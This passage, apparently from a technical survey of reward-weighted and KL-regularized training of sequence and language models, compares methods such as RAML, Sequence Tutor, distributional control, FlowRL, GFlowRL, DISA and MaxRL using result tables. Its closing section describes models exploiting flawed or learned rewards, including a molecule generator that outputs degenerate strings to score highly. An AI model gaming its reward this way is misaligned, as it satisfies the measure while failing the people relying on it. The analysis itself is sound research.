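| Small recurrent network, German–English (Edunov and colleagues) | 23.93 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional network, German–English (Edunov and colleagues) | 32.23 | 0.61 |
| Convolutional network, English–French (Edunov and colleagues) | 40.58 | 0.37 |
| The same with self-attention (Edunov and colleagues) | 41.02 | 0.20 |
| Transformer, Chinese–English (Wu and colleagues) | 24.29 | 0.75 |
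| The same with extra single-language text (Wu and colleagues) | 26.13 | 0.60 |

Within each language pair, the better starting model gained less. Scores are not comparable across pairs. The extra Chinese and English text alone added 1.84 points, more than twice as much as the reward did. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning rarely improves on strong baselines. It also mentions a system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not appear in human evaluation.

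### Gains and the spread between runs

Many of the gains were only a few times larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds. RAML gained 0.52 BLEU in the experiments by Tan and colleagues and 0.73 in those by Dai and colleagues, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.37. Minimum risk training added 0.61 points to label smoothing, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

These averages probably reflect real differences, but a single pair of runs could mislead. If scores are normally distributed with the spread Tan and colleagues found, one RAML run would score below one maximum likelihood run about 10% of the time. The effect of the reward alone is much harder to measure. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 BLEU, detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 35 runs of each method. Elbayad and colleagues report one score per setting, so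 we can't tell from their differences of 0.11 and 0.02 whether BLEU was a better reward than Hamming distance.

A fair test would start from a model with well-tuned label smoothing and noise and change only the reward. A constant reward isn't an ideal control, because subtracting the average reward leaves zero and training stops. Shuffling the rewards among each sentence's candidate translations would work better, because it would preserve the size of the updates and the spread of the weights and remove only the link between a translation and its quality. None of these studies included that control. The test would also need sentences the model hadn't trained on, since that is where Kiegeland and Kreutzer found the reward to matter. Translation quality would need to be measured by human judges or by a score other than the one used in training.

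## What changed when the target was built on a pretrained language model?

RAML's base is uniform, so the reward alone must outweigh a vast number of meaningless strings, which requires a reference output and a low temperature. With a pretrained language model as the base, the reward only has to outweigh the total probability of bad strings under the model, however many there are. Suppose the model writes an acceptable answer 1% of the time, and acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. At a temperature of about 0.22, the target gives acceptable answers half the probability, whatever the vocabulary size. The base also supplies fluency, because among answers with equal rewards, the target gives more probability to those the model was already more likely to write.

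Nobody can sample from this target directly. RAML could edit each position independently, but in a pretrained model each token depends on all the earlier ones. Developers therefore have to sample from another model and correct for the difference.

### A penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, wanted to improve networks that generate melodies and molecules. They considered RAML but found it unsuitable, because it requires a way to produce high-reward outputs near a reference, and in their tasks producing such outputs was the whole problem. For the melodies, they trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, kept a fixed copy as the base p₀, and trained another copy to maximize

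E_p[r]/c − KL(p‖p₀)

Here c is the temperature. The reward came from rules of composition, such as staying in key, repeating short motifs and not repeating single notes too often.

Jaques and colleagues credit the objective to KL control, including Todorov's work, and took their main algorithms from two existing methods, Ψ-learning and G-learning. The original Ψ-learning used the previous policy as its base and G-learning a uniform one, so using a trained sequence model was the new step. Their version of Ψ-learning estimates soft values with a recursion that adds the base's log probability to the reward for each token:

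Ψ(h, w) = r(h, w)/c + log p₀(w | h) + log Σ_u exp Ψ(hw, u)

They also tried a simpler method, ordinary Q-learning with log p₀ added to the reward. This method takes a maximum over next notes, so it has no entropy term.

| Share of notes or leaps, % | Original network | Q-learning with log p₀ | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
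| Notes in a motif | 5.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 28.7 |

In 192 paired ratings, listeners significantly preferred the melodies from all three methods to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes were about as probable under the original network as random ones. The pretrained model clearly helped, but the evidence that matching a distribution helped is weaker, since listeners rated Q-learning and Ψ-learning about equally. That comparison is imperfect, because sampling from a softmax of the Q-values after training put some randomness back.

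### Writing the target down first

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, separated the choice of target from the training. A user picks features φ(x) of a text and the average that each should have, such as "all texts are about sports" and "half of them mention a woman". Of all the distributions with these averages, the target is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model:

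q(x) = p₀(x) exp( λ·φ(x) ) / Z

This has the same form as the projection in posterior regularization, except that a fixed language model replaces the changing posterior. The sums over all texts can't be computed exactly, so the researchers draw many texts from p₀, weight each by exp(λ·φ(x)), and adjust λ until the weighted averages of φ(x) match the requested values.

One of their base models was a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. Raising that share to half requires a λ of about 2.53, which makes each biography of a woman 6.8 times as probable and every other biography about half as probable. If a constraint must hold for every text, the target is the base model restricted to texts that satisfy it.

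Training minimizes the forward KL with importance weights. The algorithm samples texts from a proposal distribution and weights each log-probability gradient by p₀(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) divided by the text's probability under the proposal. It doesn't need Z, which would only rescale every update. The proposal starts as p₀, and the trained model replaces it whenever an estimate puts the model closer to the target than the current proposal. For a rare feature, such as a word that appears in one text in 10,000, almost every early sample is useless, and useful samples become more common only as the proposal improves.

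Khalifa and colleagues credit the target to Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle and Csiszár's work on information geometry. They credit the training algorithm to an earlier paper by Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman. They cite neither posterior regularization nor RAML, so they probably arrived at the same formula independently.

Seventeen experiments with GPT-2 required a particular word, topic or sentiment in every text. The plain policy gradient satisfied the constraints fastest but produced phrases such as "beautiful beautiful quality". Reward maximization with a KL penalty satisfied them slightly more often than the new method, but with less variety and less stable training. When it was trained to produce "very positive" text, 4,418 of its 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

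The penalized objective is unlikely to be the cause. The training must have failed to reach the objective's target, which multiplies the probability of every satisfactory text by the same factor. Under that target, the sentence could reach 44% only if it already made up at least 44% of GPT-2's own very positive texts.

The new method also fell short of its targets, especially for features that started out rare.

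| Request | Feature | Requested, % | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women | Women | 50 | 7.4 | 36.7 |
| Four professions at once | Science | 40 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| | Art | 40 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| | Business | 10 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| | Sports | 10 | 19.5 | 11.9 |
| Only scientists, half women | Science | 100 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| | Women | 50 | 7.4 | 28.8 |

Because the target is explicit, these gaps measure how far training fell short of it. A developer could not have measured this from the average reward alone.

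Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, returned to training a model to match a requested mixture of answers, this time with a modern policy gradient. They sampled a group of answers to each prompt, counted how many fell in each category, and rewarded answers from categories that were rarer than requested. The reward depends on the divergence used. If a category should have 20% of the answers but has 5%, an answer in it receives a reward of 0.15 with squared error, 1.39 with reverse KL and 3 with forward KL. For uneven mixtures, both KL directions came closer to the target than squared error did.

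They also trained a model without such a target, only for correctness. The model initially wrote mathematical solutions in five languages about equally often, but after training it wrote mostly Chinese on one set of problems and mostly Spanish on another.

### The Bayesian reading and other divergences

Korbak and colleagues credit their Bayesian view of KL penalties to the control-as-inference framework that Levine describes. Under this view, a developer can approximate the posterior without training. Drawing outputs from the pretrained model and discarding the unacceptable ones gives exact samples from the model's distribution restricted to acceptable outputs, but this is slow when acceptable outputs are rare.

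They also argue that KL-penalized training works because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the text, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This shows that matching a distribution can be enough, but not that every success of reward training depends on it.

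By their own account, the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as the temperature. It also didn't explain Bai and co-authors' observation that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The family of targets partly explains this. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target at temperature τ raises the expected reward by σ²/τ and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2τ²) from the base. The gain is therefore σ√(2·KL). But this formula describes the optima at different temperatures, and a model may not pass through those optima during training.

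*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the more practical objection that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Early stopping also limits the KL divergence, but the proof of convergence to the posterior probably doesn't cover it.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which used forward KL, to a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. Each gave a different trade-off between satisfying preferences and keeping variety, and none was best everywhere. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the model and the target from their midpoint, often beat forward KL by a wide margin. The differences between divergences persisted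 in larger models.

### Trajectory balance and its normalizer

Recent work on reasoning has used a squared error instead of sampling from the target or adding a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the trajectory-balance loss is

( log Z(x) + log( p(y | x)/p₀(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/τ )²

The loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. It is zero for every answer only if p is the exponentiated-reward target. It applies the equation of path consistency learning to a whole answer, with a pretrained model as the base. The FlowRL method trains on the model's own answers and learns log Z(x) with a small extra network that reads the prompt.

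Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced this network's output with random numbers, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests went from 35.6% to 36.2%. They concluded that the learned normalizer contributed almost nothing. There is a simple reason to expect this. On fresh samples from the model, the expected gradient of the loss is

2 E_p[ ( log( p/p₀ ) − r/τ + log Z ) ∇log p ]

Log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so its term in the gradient averages to zero, like a baseline in the policy gradient. The other terms average to twice the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. Trajectory balance on a model's own samples is therefore KL-regularized reward maximization with an unusual baseline, and a wrong value of log Z adds noise without changing the average update.

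GFlowRL estimates log Z from the average over each prompt's group of sampled answers, which adds no overhead. It also clips unusually large errors. The table compares it with two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. All methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, and another language model rated the diversity of the solutions from 1 to 5.

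| Training | Accuracy on mathematics, % | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | Not reported |
| PPO | 32.0 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with a random normalizer | 36.2 | Not reported |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0 | Not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 3.93 |

GFlowRL scored 5.3 points higher than FlowRL. Clipping accounts for 3.9 of those points, so most of the improvement came from more stable training. FlowRL's gradients were very large in 55 of 421 steps, and it failed to converge on models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. GFlowRL scored 78.3% on the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 75.8% for GRPO, and 83.4% on the 235-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.4% for GRPO.

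The diversity ratings differ widely, but it is less clear that diversity made the models more useful. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GFlowRL solved 38.6% of problems per attempt and GRPO solved 32.8%. With 16 attempts per problem, GFlowRL solved 58.1% and GRPO 52.3%. GFlowRL led by about 5.8 percentage points in both cases, although a model with more varied solutions should benefit more from extra attempts.

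FlowRL and GFlowRL divide the log ratio by the length of the answer so that long answers don't dominate the loss. For answers of equal length, this also divides the temperature by that length. With 1,000-token answers and GFlowRL's temperature of 0.125, the target would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e⁸⁰⁰⁰, making it practically the pretrained model restricted to correct answers. This may be why accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% when Liu and colleagues varied the temperature fifteenfold.

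### Estimating the normalizer in advance

With a fixed base and a fixed reward, Z(x) doesn't depend on the model in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, therefore estimate it before training begins. A much larger model writes eight answers to each prompt, and importance weights correct for the difference between this model and the base:

Z(x) ≈ average of ( p₀(y | x) / p_T(y | x) ) exp( r(x, y)/τ )

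where p_T is the larger model. They fit a small network to the logarithms of these estimates, freeze it, and use it in the trajectory-balance loss on the trained model's own answers. Their comparison includes GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes its correction for outdated samples over whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Training | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, % | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base, % | Diversity, Qwen2.5-7B |
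|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 29.7 | 3.90 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 49.4 | 3.02 |
| GSPO | 29.3 | 62.7 | 2.97 |
| FlowRL | 33.2 | 64.8 | 3.40 |
| DISA | 33.5 | 65.5 | 3.72 |

DISA kept more diversity than the other trained models, but its lead in accuracy is too small to rely on. DISA scores 61.3% on Qwen3-4B-Base in another comparison in the same paper, and the gap between its two scores is several times its lead over FlowRL. On that model, GSPO differs from DISA by 2.8 points but from GRPO by 13.3, so the comparison with reward maximization depends heavily on the baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, FlowRL beats GRPO by 0.4 points here and by 3.2 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

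The diversity ratings from the two papers can't be compared either, since GRPO was rated 3.02 in one and 1.21 in the other with the same starting model. On programming tasks, where diversity should help over 16 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 51.5% with DISA and 50.8% with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues also used a smaller model to write the answers, and average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 37.1%. This seems to conflict with the finding that random normalizers do no harm, but the size of the error may explain the difference. Suppose the base model answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and correct answers get a reward of 1 while wrong ones get 0. At Wang and colleagues' temperature of 1/15, the true log Z is about 8.1. If none of the eight sampled answers is correct, the estimate misses nearly all of this. The random numbers that Liu and colleagues used had a standard deviation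 of only 1, so they added much less noise.

Training on the larger model's answers also helped without DISA. Ordinary maximum likelihood on the correct ones raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 47.5%, though this was well below DISA's score.

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a forward-KL method to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order. The method samples answers from a recent copy of the model and weights them towards the exponentiated-reward target. The weights are positive and add up to 1 over the answers to each prompt, even if every answer is wrong. With small batches, plain maximum likelihood would therefore reinforce wrong answers. Subtracting a baseline from the weights helps to correct this. In the best case, accuracy was 39.6 percentage points higher than with earlier reinforcement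 learning methods for such models.

### Raising the logarithm of the success rate

MaxRL, which Tajwar and co-authors introduced in 2026, does not use a fixed base model. In its limiting form, it maximizes log E_p[r] for each prompt, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. By the identity that Huang and colleagues proved, this is forward-KL training towards the model's own correct answers, so the target changes as the model is trained. The samples also come from the current model.

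The objective is close to the softmax policy gradient's log E_p[exp(r)]. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a low temperature τ, log E_p[exp(r/τ)] is approximately the log of the success rate plus 1/τ, so the two objectives differ only by a constant. The idea also goes back to Dayan and Hinton's probability of success.

MaxRL's gradient for a prompt is the ordinary policy gradient divided by the success rate. This multiplies the gradient by 100 for a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and by 2 for one it answers correctly half the time. Within a single question, the expected update has the same direction as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The objective does nothing to restore a correct answer that has become rare, so the diversity that MaxRL is reputed to preserve must come from giving more weight to hard questions.

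Huang and colleagues propose a penalty to address that problem. It limits how far the distribution among correct answers can drift, without penalizing the model for moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones. An ordinary KL penalty penalizes both changes.

### Is one good answer enough?

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that most question answering should not aim to match a distribution. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and any one of them earns full marks. Reproducing how often an expert would write each one adds work without benefiting the user.

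Suppose a learner sees questions with correct answers but no rewards. If a question has ten correct answers, there are 1,023 possible experts who choose uniformly from some subset of them, and the number multiplies with every further question. A learner has to tell these experts apart to match the right one, but not to answer correctly. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail in this setting even when there are few candidate rules for what counts as correct. They give another learner that succeeds, using a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

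The proof applies most directly to imitating demonstrations, where the expert's distribution is arbitrary. It doesn't cover methods that observe rewards and start from a pretrained model, whose target requires no knowledge of an expert's habits. But with these methods too, if a user needs one correct answer, the proportions among correct answers matter only if they improve accuracy or later attempts. The small gains over 16 attempts suggest that this benefit is modest. For balanced biographies or synthetic data, however, the proportions are the goal, and a method that aims only for correct answers can't provide them.

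### When the reward is wrong

Matching a target exactly is useful only if the target is a good one. In the molecule experiment by Jaques and colleagues, the reward favoured valid molecules that looked easy to synthesize and suitable as drugs, but the network learned to write the single letter "N", or long chains of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high score. The researchers added penalties for both. The final network raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8% and doubled one of the target measures, but a separate score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, partly because the original network already produced carbon very often.

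A pretrained base model protects against a flawed reward only if the temperature is high enough. Suppose that good answers receive a reward of 1, and that a useless answer with a base probability of one in a million receives 2 because of an error in the reward. If the base model almost always gives good answers, the target gives the useless one about 2% of the probability at τ = 0.1 and 99.8% at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.05, a model that never gives the useless answer is further from the target than one that usually does, so training that matches the target more closely makes the answers worse.

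Rewards learned from human judgements are especially likely to contain such errors. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of only 68% and 72%, and note that models can exploit weaknesses in a learned reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments by Gao and co-authors in which an explicit KL penalty led to a higher learned reward, but not a higher true reward, at the same distance from the original model.

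The target also inherits flaws from the pretrained model. If a reward measures only how well written a biography is, and biographies of women and men score equally well, the share of biographies about women stays at the pretrained model's 7.4% at every temperature.
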